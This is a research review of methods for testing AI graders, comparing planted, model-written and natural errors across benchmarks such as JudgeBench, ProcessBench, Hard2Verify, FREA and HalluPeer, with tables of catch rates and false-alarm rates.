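*When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument about superficial checking more precise for graders that decide whether scientific evidence supports a claim. A claim usually makes several assertions. A thorough grader accepts the claim only if the evidence supports all of them, while a grader that takes a shortcut accepts it whenever the evidence supports the most prominent one.

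If a test's makers always falsify c*, both graders reject every false claim and accept every true one, so their scores are identical. To distinguish the graders, a test needs claims in which c* is true and some other assertion is false. For example, if a trial report shows that a drug worked in 40% of the patients who finished treatment, a claim might give the correct figure but apply it to all the patients who enrolled.

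Liu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to write plausible false claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. Starting from a true claim, the model lists five facts that appear directly in the evidence, three relationships that combine those facts, and three conclusions that combine the relationships. It then corrupts one relationship or conclusion, leaves the five facts intact, and writes a false claim based on the error. One of the researchers reviewed 685 of these claims and kept 583, discarding those that were ambiguous or accidentally true.

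In all three areas, all eight commercial models in the study caught fewer of the new false claims than of the false claims in existing benchmarks. The catch rate fell by 5–14 percentage points for clinical trials, 2–15 for tables and 5–27 for charts. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest drop, from 87.3% to 60.6% on charts. GPT-5.4 fell from 92.5% to 87.7% on charts, but it also rejected 44.1% of the true claims, so some of its apparent robustness may come from rejecting claims more often in general. Stricter prompts likewise led Gemini to catch more of the new false claims but reject more true ones.

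Liu and colleagues interpret the drop to mean that the models check only the most prominent assertion. It could also mean that the models check everything but fail at the harder reasoning. Their follow-up gives some support to this second explanation. Giving the models a list of the relevant facts did not consistently help, but giving them the relationships between the facts did, which suggests that the models had trouble combining facts they could already find.

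The study doesn't cleanly compare random edits with model-written errors, because only the false claims about clinical trials in the existing benchmarks came from edits to numbers and wording. Experts rewrote the ones about charts, and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, wrote the ones about tables. Catch rates on tables therefore fell even though models wrote both the old and the new errors. Style and length don't seem to explain the drops either. Longer and more formal versions of the old false claims were about as easy to reject as the originals, and a fluent error can still be easy to catch if it is in the most obvious place.

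### The same grader on random and model-written negatives

The closest thing to a direct comparison is an experiment in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), which tests whether models understand the kinds of text they can write. GPT-4 had to pick the correct response from several candidates in two tasks, summarising news articles (XSUM) and continuing a conversation based on a document (FaithDial). The easy wrong candidates were correct responses to other items, so they were about something else. For the hard ones, the researchers swapped up to two entities at random and had GPT-4 write from altered source text.

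On the summaries, GPT-4 chose correctly 100% of the time against the easy candidates and 19% against the hard ones. Its accuracy fell much less on FaithDial. GPT-3.5 showed the same trend, while people remained accurate at both levels of difficulty.

On XSUM, a perfect score on the easy test was compatible with failing most of the harder items, so an easy test can be very misleading. The result doesn't show that model-written errors are harder than random edits in general, because the hard candidates combined random swaps with model writing and were compared only with off-topic responses, which are about the crudest negatives available. The low score may also reflect a preference for better writing. People had written the correct summaries, and the paper's human raters often preferred GPT-4's responses for their style and detail, so GPT-4 may have picked the better-written summary without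 giving much weight to its accuracy. It would still be a poor grader of accuracy, but a developer might be able to fix that with clearer instructions.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, September 2026) compares negatives of different difficulty more cleanly, though its experiment trains an encoder rather than testing a grader. An encoder converts a text into a list of numbers, and this one learns to give similar numbers to answers that state the same fact. The researchers used it to compare 20 answers that a model had given to the same question, assuming that disagreement among them suggests the model is wrong.

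They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows the mean AUROC over 18 combinations of model and dataset.

| Negatives used in training | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers to the same question | 0.759 |
| Answers to other questions | 0.705 |
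| None (correct answers only) | 0.650 |
| No training at all | 0.679 |

Hoche and colleagues think same-question negatives work better because the topic is shared, which forces the encoder to focus on the fact that differs. This fits the older findings on chatbot replies. But the hard negatives in their experiment were natural errors that Llama 3.1 8B made while trying to answer correctly. The experiment therefore supports using negatives that closely resemble good answers, but gives no reason to prefer errors written on request.

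## The case for mistakes models make while trying to be right

The case for testing graders on natural errors is that ordinary responses contain the same kind. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, reject mistakes made on request because such mistakes can't show how a grader performs in realistic settings. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, raise a similar objection to PRMBENCH, a set of solutions in which GPT-4o planted errors. Neither paper runs the same graders on planted and natural errors, so the objection rests mostly on how the two kinds of error arise.

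### How the two kinds of error arise

A model asked for a plausible wrong solution to the train problem can usually produce the right one. It changes a step of that solution, writing 2 h 50 min instead of 2 h 30 min. The model can therefore normally locate and describe an error it was told to make, and often the prompt named that error. When a model makes the same mistake while trying to be right, the mistake comes from a gap it didn't detect, and it writes the rest of the solution as it would a correct one.

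If this is right, natural errors should include kinds that nobody thought to put in a prompt, and they should be hard to catch for a grader with the same gap as the model that made them. Pandit and colleagues describe an olympiad solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality holds at one point and then treated it as an identity between polynomials. The open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. Someone could ask a model for "an unjustified generalisation", but the model would still have to find a place where one looks natural.

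Not every natural error comes from a lasting gap, though. When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 graded their own olympiad solutions, they generally graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models must have recognised some of their own mistakes.

### Pairs of answers from one model

Researchers collect natural errors by having a model answer many questions, checking the answers against a reference, a program or an expert's judgement, and keeping the wrong ones. To make the test fairer, *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept only the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once. The grader is shown a right answer and a wrong one and has to choose the right one. There are 350 such pairs, covering general knowledge,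 reasoning, mathematics and coding.

Both answers come from the same model because using two models can let a grader pick the correct answer without judging correctness. The weaker model's errors may be obvious, the two styles may differ, and graders tend to favour responses from their own model. Using one model removes much of this problem, but the automatic check that labels the answers can introduce another clue. Tan and colleagues found that the check had marked some correct answers wrong over small formatting differences, which would have let a grader choose by format. They had GPT-4o-mini check every answer as well, and dropped those on which the two checks disagreed.

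Each grader saw every pair in both orders and got no credit for a pair if its two verdicts contradicted each other. GPT-4o scored 56.6% with a prompt that had it write its own answer first. A grader that guessed at random each time would score 25% under this rule, so GPT-4o was further above chance than Tan and colleagues suggest when they call its score slightly better than guessing. The reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest setting, scored 80.9% and got all 42 coding pairs right. That model dates from early 2025, so the coding pairs probably can't distinguish between the best graders of late 2026.

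Tan and colleagues also made 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. As a grader, Claude scored higher than GPT-4o on the pairs made from GPT-4o's answers (64.3% to 56.6%) but lower on the pairs made from its own (44.8% to 53.9%). A ranking on natural errors can therefore depend on which model made the errors, which is a good reason to use more than one source. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* still used both sets of pairs in April 2026.

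### Errors inside long solutions

Checking final answers against a key misses mistakes in solutions that still reach the right answer. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had people with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics read 3,400 solutions from 12 open models and mark the first wrong step. They marked only the first because later steps can follow correctly from a wrong value, and whether those steps are wrong is debatable. Among solutions with the right final answer, errors appeared in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for the hardest olympiad-level problems. A collection that relied on the answer key would therefore label many flawed solutions to hard problems as good.

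The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which the grader finds the first wrong step and the share of correct solutions it accepts. The harmonic mean is low if either share is low, so a grader can't do well by accepting everything. *GPRM* (2026) reports average scores of 61.9 out of 100 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for o1-mini. Both models are from 2024, and the best graders of late 2026 presumably have little room left to improve on this set.

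Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify because stronger models had outgrown earlier test sets. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote proofs and solutions for 80 recent olympiad-level problems, and experts marked all 1,860 steps of the 200 responses the researchers kept. GPT-5 scored highest of the 29 graders, with 85.8 for judging individual steps and 69.7 for finding the first error. On finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The weaker graders failed mainly because they accepted almost every step.

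These drops are as large as any that people report when they swap easy negatives for hard ones, even though both sets consist of natural errors. The problems in Hard2Verify are harder, the models that solved them are stronger, and the marking is stricter, since a step fails if it lacks justification or builds on an earlier mistake. So a developer can't predict the catch rate just from knowing that the errors are natural.

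A newer set, VerifierBench, contains 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. The first slip in a proof is often not the one that invalidates it, so Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. The table gives results for some of the models current in July 2026. The last column counts a catch only if another model judged that the grader's explanation agreed sufficiently with the experts' analysis.

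| Grader | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Catch rate, with a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 73.3% | 21.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 21.9% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 4.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 3.6% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote better proofs than DeepSeek-V4-Pro at undergraduate level and equally good ones at doctoral level, but it caught only about half as many invalid proofs. Part of the difference is that Claude flagged proofs as invalid less readily, since it also raised far fewer false alarms. GPT-5.5 gave no sound explanation for about a quarter of the invalid proofs it caught.

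These rates don't apply to ordinary proofs. The errors are natural, but Kong and colleagues had a smaller model check each candidate proof several times and kept only the proofs on which its verdicts varied.

### Arranging for models to fail

Strong models make few mistakes on easy tasks, and tasks that require specialist knowledge are expensive to mark. Kamoi and colleagues took a middle course with ReaLMistake, a set of 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. They designed three tasks that people can mark with high-school mathematics and Wikipedia but that models of the time often got wrong:

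- writing a mathematics problem that meets several requirements at once;
- checking every detail of a claim against a passage;
- answering a factual question, or recognising that it contains a false premise.

GPT-4 made errors in about 62% of its responses and Llama in about 80%. In Belikova and Rykov's terms, this way of collecting errors is semi-natural. In the third task it overlaps with planting errors, because GPT-4 inserted some of the false premises in the questions.

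The January 2024 version of GPT-4 caught 60% of the errors in GPT-4's mathematics problems, but only 12% in the claim-checking task and 13% in the false-premise task. People caught 82%, 95% and 86% respectively, on small samples. Llama 2 70B caught 75–83%, but it mostly flagged good responses about as often as bad ones. These models are more than two years old, so their 2024 results don't show how well current models catch errors.

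The compromise gives researchers many genuine errors for the money, but a grader could do well on ReaLMistake and still miss the errors its users see most often.

### Errors from real conversations

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) argues that even natural answers to benchmark questions are too artificial, because real users ask messier and more varied things. Its benchmark, AuthenHallu, comes from a public collection of a million chats. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of 800 responses (31.4%), and in 60% of responses to questions about mathematics and numbers.

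Of the six open models tested as graders, Qwen-3-32B had the best overall score. It caught 64.5% of the hallucinated responses, and its reported precision implies a false-alarm rate of about 17%. Gemma-3-27B caught 72.1%, with a false-alarm rate of about 28%. Majority votes among several models did not beat the best single model, which suggests that the models tend to miss the same errors.

The 31.4% comes from chats held between April and August 2023, so it doesn't estimate how often chatbots hallucinate today. The researchers also kept only English conversations with exactly two exchanges, and left out unsafe ones and topic groups made up mainly of stories or code. Their definition of hallucination is broad. When one user asked how to make amphetamines, the model gave a general description of the drug. The annotators labelled this a hallucination because it doesn't answer the request, but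 many people would call it an indirect refusal. A grader that looked only for false statements would correctly pass this reply but be marked wrong.

### Expert time, rare errors and missed errors

Natural errors are slow to collect because somebody has to find them. ReaLMistake took about 90 hours of expert time, or six minutes per response. Hard2Verify took over 500 hours for 200 responses, or more than two and a half hours each.

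Money doesn't entirely solve the shortage of rare errors. Only 9 of AuthenHallu's 251 hallucinations contradicted something else in the conversation, and a grader that caught all nine could still have a true catch rate of just 66%. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a similar shortage. Among 587 runs of clinical agents that the benchmark's own grader had accepted, a rule-based checker flagged nine. In all nine, the agent rightly placed no order but never looked up the laboratory result that should have justified the decision. The flagged runs included no dangerous orders on which to compare graders, so the study injected faults. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) also injected errors, because its experiment on human readers needed them at known places in several formats.

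Experts also miss errors or disagree about them. In AuthenHallu, three annotators labelled the first half of the conversations and reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.591, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One person labelled the second half alone. If annotators overlook an error, the response goes into the set as a good one, and a grader's correct detection of that error is counted as a false alarm.

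Extra annotators help, but discarding the solutions they disagree on changes which errors remain. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues assigned three experts to each solution, added up to two more if they disagreed, and discarded the solution if no three agreed, which removed about 30% of the solutions. Among the solutions kept for the hardest problems, the first three experts agreed on 80% of the correct ones but only 48% of the faulty ones. ProcessBench therefore probably contains too few of the errors that people find hardest to locate, which may well be the ones that graders miss too.

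Most projects don't check their labels thoroughly. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) note that the annotators of PRM800K, a popular training set for step-by-step graders, qualified by agreeing with reference labels more than 75% of the time. They conclude that up to a quarter of its labels could be wrong. That is a worst case, but a grader trained on wrong labels can learn the annotators' mistakes.

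### How collections age

A collection of natural errors records what certain models got wrong at a certain time. ProcessBench's solutions come from open models of 2024, and *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (October 2026) still tests its methods on the solutions from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Old sets can also leak into graders' training data. The best grader scored 97% on the reasoning section of an earlier benchmark, and Tan and colleagues suspect leakage because the section draws on data related to PRM800K, which developers often use to train graders.

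Newer models' errors also seem to be harder to catch. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared 15 graders on failed attempts by four web agents at the same tasks. Every grader accepted failures from the weakest agent, Llama 3.3, less often than the other agents' failures (by 6.7 percentage points on average), and failures from the strongest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more often (by 5.0 points on average). Four agents are too few to establish a trend, so Li tested 35 coding agents and found the same pattern. In a follow-up with eight more, the rank correlation between an agent's success rate and how readily graders accepted its failures on the same tasks averaged 0.94.

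The coding results rely on software tests to decide which attempts failed, and such tests sometimes reject valid work. If the tests reject more valid work from stronger agents, some of the grader's extra acceptances are correct. No person has yet reviewed the code to check whether this happens. However, the web-agent results show the same pattern using experts' labels. Hard2Verify is also consistent with this pattern. When the three models that wrote its solutions were used as graders, all three caught errors most easily in the solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three at solving the problems.

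A developer who runs a fixed set of labelled errors every month will not see that the grader is missing more and more of a new model's failures because, as Li explains, the score on a fixed set can change only if the grader changes. To detect the decline, the developer has to pay experts again to label errors from the new model.

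## Whether catching planted errors predicts catching real ones

Planting errors costs much less than paying experts to label repeatedly, but it is a good substitute only if a grader's results on planted errors predict how well it will do on real ones.

A test with planted errors might predict a grader's catch rate on real errors, or it might only predict which of several graders is best. Suppose one grader catches 95% of planted errors and 60% of real ones, while another catches 90% and 50%. The test overstates both graders' catch rates on real errors, but a developer who used it to choose between them would still choose the better one.

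*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) is an early example of strong results on planted errors. It introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to point out faults in code. Both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes per task. The contractors knew Python but sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge a task required, so better-qualified people might have narrowed the gap. CriticGPT's training also included tampered code, which makes its success on inserted bugs less surprising. A catch rate on inserted bugs doesn't by itself show how many naturally occurring bugs a critic would find.

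### Planted and real errors in database answers

Venkat and Anjali tested a confidence score on both kinds of error. The score combines checks by ordinary code, such as whether every table in a query exists, with judgements by the small model GPT-5 mini, such as whether the answer covers the whole question. It also tends to be higher when five attempts at the question agree.

The researchers took GPT-5.1 answers labelled "correct" and planted eight kinds of error in them, 60 of each kind. If an error changed the query, they ran the changed query and had the model rewrite its answer to match the new result. Ordinary code can detect four of the eight kinds, such as a query to a table that doesn't exist, and the score withheld all 240 of those answers. Detecting the other four kinds depends on GPT-5 mini's judgement. The table compares these four with GPT-5.1's real wrong answers to the 1,534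 questions of BIRD, a public benchmark. The comparison group is the same 60 answers before the change for each kind of planted error, and all the correct answers for real errors.

| Error | Wrong answers withheld | Comparison group withheld | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: wrong time window | 90.0% | 41.7% | 48 points |
| Planted: wrong calculation over the rows | 75.0% | 38.3% | 37 points |
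| Planted: flipped intent | 75.0% | 33.3% | 42 points |
| Planted: partial answer | 70.0% | 33.3% | 37 points |
| Real errors | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8 points |

The figures for planted errors overstate how well the score catches errors, because answers it had already withheld would have counted as catches even if the planted error had made no difference. Subtracting the comparison group's figure corrects for this. The same correction leaves very little of the result on real errors, because the score was only 8 percentage points more likely to withhold a wrong answer than a correct one. In two later runs, one on BIRD and one on another benchmark, Spider, the difference was about 6 points.

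The score withheld so many correct answers mainly because of remarks unrelated to the question. The system instructed GPT-5.1 to add comparisons and interpretation to every answer, and the score dropped sharply whenever GPT-5 mini found an unsupported claim. One answer, for instance, called a superpower frequent in the data based on a single count. Such claims are a real fault, but they are poor predictors of whether the main answer is right. Of the answers that contained one, 71.9% were correct, compared with 72.9% of all answers.

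The real errors also differed in kind from the planted ones. GPT-5.1 rarely invented a table, but the planted test had as many invented tables as any other type of error. More typically, GPT-5.1 wrote a valid query that answered a different question from the one the user asked. If all five attempts misread the question in the same way, their agreement raises the score.

However, the mix of kinds can't explain the whole gap. The difference was 37 points even for the kind of planted error that the score handled worst, so no mixture of the eight kinds could bring it down to 8 points. The real errors must have included other kinds of mistake, or harder examples of the same kinds.

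Venkat and Anjali also measured what the checks added to a simple rule based only on agreement among the five attempts. On Spider, the checks removed 166 answers from the group that users would see without a warning, but 157 of those answers were correct. The other nine were wrong, and users would still see them, with a warning. The checks did not make the system withhold any more wrong answers. So checks that caught every planted error had almost no benefit on real ones, at least on public benchmarks with clean databases. They might do more on messier company records.

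Another model, GPT-5.4, supplied the labels, and they are not very stable. A rebuilt version of the labeller changed the labels of 114 BIRD answers from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. If those 114 answers were right, and the score withheld them about as often as other correct answers, it withheld roughly 47% of the truly wrong ones. That would still be well below the result for planted errors. Venkat and Anjali founded the company that sells the system, but this seems unlikely to have produced the gap, because their findings are unflattering to the system.

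### Three kinds of error on one chemistry task

*FREA* makes a broader comparison, because its 751 chemical reactions include natural errors, instructed errors and perturbed negatives, and chemists labelled all of them by the same standard. The task comes from planning how to make a molecule. A retrosynthesis model works backwards from the target molecule to a set of starting materials, and a grader decides whether the proposed reaction is feasible. The benchmark contains:

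- 282 proposals from eight retrosynthesis models, which are the reactions that a grader would screen in use;
- 87 edits of recorded reactions by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to make the reactions infeasible but superficially coherent;
- 289 reactions that a program altered by one of five methods;
- 93 laboratory records with a yield of zero.

Two chemists judged each reaction without knowing where it came from. Their labels were necessary because many of the supposed failures turned out to be feasible. The table shows how two recent language models, given only a written definition of feasibility, did on the first three groups.

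| Reactions | Claude Opus 5: catch rate | Claude Opus 5: false-alarm rate | GPT-6 Astra: catch rate | GPT-6 Astra: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals from retrosynthesis models | 57.6% | 17.8% | 44.7% | 11.2% |
| Edits that a model wrote on request | 90.9% | 38.7% | 67.3% | 28.1% |
| Changes that a program made | 90.2% | 66.7% | 73.8% | 48.5% |

Both graders caught a far smaller share of the natural errors than of the planted ones. The differences, 23 and 33 percentage points, are too large to be due to chance with 85 infeasible proposals and 55 infeasible edits by models. A developer who had tested Claude Opus 5 only on planted errors would have expected it to miss about one infeasible proposal in ten, but it missed more than four in ten.

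But the false-alarm rates fell too. Claude rejected at least 83% of the infeasible reactions from each of the program's five methods, but also two-thirds of the feasible ones. This suggests that the high catch rates on planted errors come partly from a tendency to reject altered reactions whether or not they are feasible. Youden's J, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, accounts for this. For Claude it is 0.40 on the proposals, 0.52 on the model-written edits and 0.24 on the program's changes, and GPT-6 Astra's results follow the same order. By this measure, the program's changes were the hardest to judge, and a test made of them would understate how well both graders separate good proposals from bad ones.

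That last comparison is less certain than the catch rates. The feasible reactions among the program's changes are the 33 that were meant to be infeasible but weren't. They probably look stranger than the good proposals a grader normally sees, so the false-alarm rate on them may not apply to other proposals.

#### One grader and five ways of making negatives

The program's five methods also gave very different results for the same grader. Chemformer, a specialised model, predicts what a set of reactants will produce, and the probability it gives to the proposed product can serve as a feasibility score. *FREA* measures the quality of such scores by AUROC, given here as a percentage, so 50 is no better than chance.

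| How the program made the reaction | Chemformer's AUROC |
|---|---|
| Split the product at a different place to get new reactants | 26.2 |
| Added atoms to the reactants | 44.7 |
| Swapped in similar reactants from another reaction | 83.5 |
| Applied a different reaction rule to get a new product | 87.5 |
| Applied a series of elementary steps to get a new product | 94.9 |

Chemformer looks nearly perfect when tested only with the last method, but when tested only with the first, it usually scores infeasible reactions above feasible ones. Its AUROC on the retrosynthesis models' proposals was 76.7, a figure a developer could not have predicted from the five planted results.

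Language models' catch rates can depend on how the errors are planted too. GPT-6 Astra caught 96.2% of the infeasible reactions with swapped reactants but only 40.7% of those that split the product at a different place. The lower rate is close to the 44.7% it caught of the real infeasible proposals, perhaps because retrosynthesis models also have to decide where to split a molecule. But Claude caught 83.3% of the reactions with a different split and only 57.6% of the real infeasible proposals, so this method wouldn't have predicted its catch rate on them.

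### Peer reviews, where real errors were not harder

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that planted errors can stand in for real ones. Its graders look for claims in scientific peer reviews that the reviewed paper contradicts or doesn't support. A model planted such claims in human-written reviews by rewriting individual sentences, following instructions for each type of error, such as a wrong number or the wrong name for a method.

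To find real errors, two experts compared 1,161 reviews from the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2024 with the papers under review. Without using any grader's output, they found errors in 20 reviews (1.7%). The table compares the graders' results on these reviews with their catch rates on reviews from the same conference that contain planted errors.

| Grader | Planted errors caught | Real errors caught | False-alarm rate on real reviews |
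|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 61% | 19 of 20 | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 85% | 20 of 20 | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on planted errors | 87% | 16 of 20 | 23.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 20 of 20 | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 17 of 20 | 0.3% |

Lin and colleagues emphasise the trained version of Qwen3-32B, which found all 20 real errors although its training data contained only planted ones. This is encouraging, but 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 83%. The untrained version found 19, so training can't explain much of the catch rate, though it did reduce false alarms. The trained grader flagged 272 reviews to find the 20 errors. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 20 reviews and was right about 17, which many conference organisers would probably prefer.

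None of the graders tested on both sets did clearly worse on the real errors, and untrained Qwen3-32B did much better on them. This suggests that the planted errors were at least as hard as the real ones, but the two tests also seem to have differed in some other way. If half the reviews in the planted set had a planted error, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy and catch rate imply that it flagged about 80% of the reviews without one. Its false-alarm rate on the real reviews was 33.0%. Both sets come from the same conference, so a gap that large suggests that the prompts, the evidence given to the graders or the selection of reviews differed, and any of these could also have changed the catch rates.

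The real errors in this study are also mistakes by human reviewers, so the result may not apply to models' mistakes. In a separate check, the researchers inspected 200 passages that their trained grader had flagged and confirmed 11 as errors. In one, the reviewer wrote that a system used the language model Phi-3 when the paper said Phi-2. In another, the reviewer wrote that a method minimises a quantity that it actually maximises. Both resemble planted errors because each gets one detail wrong in an otherwise reasonable sentence. Because the grader flagged these examples, they may resemble its training data more than most real errors do. Still, if human errors usually look like this, it isn't surprising that a grader that catches planted errors also catches human ones.

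The experts might also have overlooked the subtlest errors. If they did, the 20 they found would be easier to catch than average, and the graders' results on them would look too good.

### Whether planted errors rank graders correctly

Planted errors can give the wrong ranking of graders as well as the wrong catch rate. *FREA* reports results for nine graders, and their order on the real proposals bears little relation to their order on planted errors. When the graders are ranked by the average of the catch rate and the share of good reactions accepted, the rank correlation is -0.25 between the real proposals and the model-written edits, and -0.52 between the real proposals and the program's changes. One version of BARTSmiles, another specialised model, was the best of the nine on real proposals and the second worst on model-written edits. Claude Opus 5 was the best on those edits but fifth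 on the proposals.

These negative correlations are only weak evidence that planted errors reverse the order, partly because the nine graders include several versions of the same models. Most of the specialised graders also needed a cut-off to turn their scores into verdicts, and a badly placed cut-off can lower a grader's result on one group much more than on another. AUROC needs no cut-off, but it is available for only five graders. By AUROC, the rank correlation with the real proposals is 0.10 for the model-written edits and 0.60 for the program's changes. With five graders, neither figure would be surprising if the true correlation were zero. A developer choosing a grader for this task would therefore have little reason to rely on results from planted errors.

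The trained graders in *HalluPeer* show a smaller reversal. Qwen2.5-7B was slightly more accurate than Qwen3-32B on planted errors (88% to 86%), but on real reviews it found four fewer of the 20 errors and raised slightly more false alarms. With so few real errors, the reversal could easily be due to chance.

#### OptArgus

A much larger set of real errors comes from *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of optimization modelling, in which a language model turns a description of a planning problem into equations and code that a solver can run. The team made 1,266 faulty solutions, each with a single injected error, from 484 that experts had confirmed as correct. Thirteen models also attempted the same 484 problems, and experts labelled all 6,292 results.

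The study compared two graders based on the same language model. One checks a whole solution in a single pass. The other, OptArgus, uses specialised prompts to check the objective, variables, constraints and code separately, then combines the findings.

| Measure | Single pass | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions flagged | 51.7% | 14.7% |
| Injected errors: first diagnosis in the right broad category | 72.3% | 76.7% |
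| Natural errors: F1 | 0.521 | 0.617 |

The bottom two rows measure different things, so the drop from 0.767 to 0.617 isn't a loss of 15 percentage points and doesn't show whether natural errors were harder to catch. The 0.767 for injected errors counts only those that OptArgus put in the right category. It may have noticed others but miscategorized them, so its catch rate was at least 76.7% and could have been much higher. The 0.617 for natural errors is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the share of flagged solutions that are wrong. That score is possible with any catch rate from about 45% to 100%.

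The results are more useful for ranking designs. OptArgus beat the single-pass grader on both injected and natural errors, and again when the researchers repeated the comparison with a different underlying model. This is some evidence that testing with injected errors can show which design is better. But with only two designs, a test unrelated to real performance would still pick the right one half the time.

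The labels also show how much a planted set can differ from the natural mix of errors. The experts recorded 1,126 problems with variables but only 92 with objectives, such as maximising a cost that should be minimised. Objective errors make up about 4% of the natural labels but 18 of the 83 error types in the researchers' classification, so they would make up about 22% of a planted set with equal numbers of each type. Such a set would favour a grader that is especially good at catching objective errors, even though that strength rarely matters in use.

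#### Damage levels in place of human ratings

The highest agreement between planted errors and human judgement comes from *LLM as a Meta-Judge*. It concerns automatic metrics, which give a text a score by comparing it with a reference text. Researchers normally validate a metric by checking how well its scores follow human ratings. The paper replaces the ratings with planted damage:

1. A language model rewrites each reference text at one of six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase to severe hallucination.
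2. For each metric, the researchers calculate the rank correlation between its scores and the level of damage, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Call this r_syn.
3. For the same metric, they calculate the rank correlation between its scores and human ratings of real outputs. Call this r_hum.
4. They calculate the rank correlation between the r_syn and r_hum values across all the metrics, which they call the meta-correlation.

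A meta-correlation of 1 means that planted damage and human ratings put the metrics in the same order. On question answering it exceeded 0.9 in several settings, all with Czech or Slovak questions or their English translations. On an English question-answering set it ranged from 0.21 to 0.87, depending on which model did the damage and how it was prompted. On summarisation it was 0.83 with one model and 0.04 with another. On translation it was mostly between 0.27 and 0.54. Czech to Ukrainian was higher, at 0.79–0.95, but the paper attributes part of that to a technical fault in one metric. ROUGE discarded Cyrillic letters and so did very badly on both tests, which made the order easier to predict.

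A meta-correlation above 0.9 means that planted errors and human ratings rank the metrics in nearly the same order. It is not a catch rate, and it could stay that high even if a metric's scores followed planted damage closely but real errors only loosely, as long as the order of the metrics stayed the same. The metrics were older measures such as BLEU, or small trained models, and none was a language model acting as a grader. Some versions of BLEU did badly against both human ratings and planted damage, and a few clear failures like these can raise the correlation without helping anyone choose between two good metrics.

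The variation is a bigger practical problem, because a developer who has no human ratings can't tell whether the planted damage will produce a correlation of 0.83 or 0.04. The paper acknowledges that a new task may still need a small pilot with human annotators.

Some planted tests do rank graders fairly well, as Ludwick and Hsiao's criterion-specific edits did, but it takes real errors to find out which.

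### Training on planted errors

Training experiments provide another kind of evidence. A model that learns from planted errors to recognise mistakes in general should also recognise natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens in small models learning to correct themselves. Because the study is about training, its results don't directly measure how well planted errors test a finished grader.

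The researchers trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on worked solutions to four-digit multiplication problems and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained between one and four errors, each followed by a set admission of the mistake and then the correct step. The researchers generated the errors using rules based on mistakes that similar models made.

They also checked whether the rules covered real mistakes in multiplication. For each model, they collected 100 solutions with natural errors and generated 10,000 synthetic errors at the point where each solution first went wrong. The model's exact wrong step was among the synthetic errors in 95.3–99.0% of cases. The usual objection that planted errors leave out real ones therefore hardly applies here.

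The trained models still did much worse on natural errors.

| Model and task | Synthetic errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Recognising an error was also easier than correcting it. Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the synthetic multiplication errors but only 40% of the natural ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the original wrong step a quarter of the time.

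Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's natural errors depend on their context in a way that synthetic errors don't. A rule can put a wrong digit in any step, including one that is easy for the model. The model itself writes a wrong digit where it judges that digit to be correct, and it may well make the same misjudgement when it checks the step. The finding is good evidence that natural errors come from gaps the model can't detect. But the natural errors came from a version of the same model with slightly different training, and a grader with different gaps might catch them easily.

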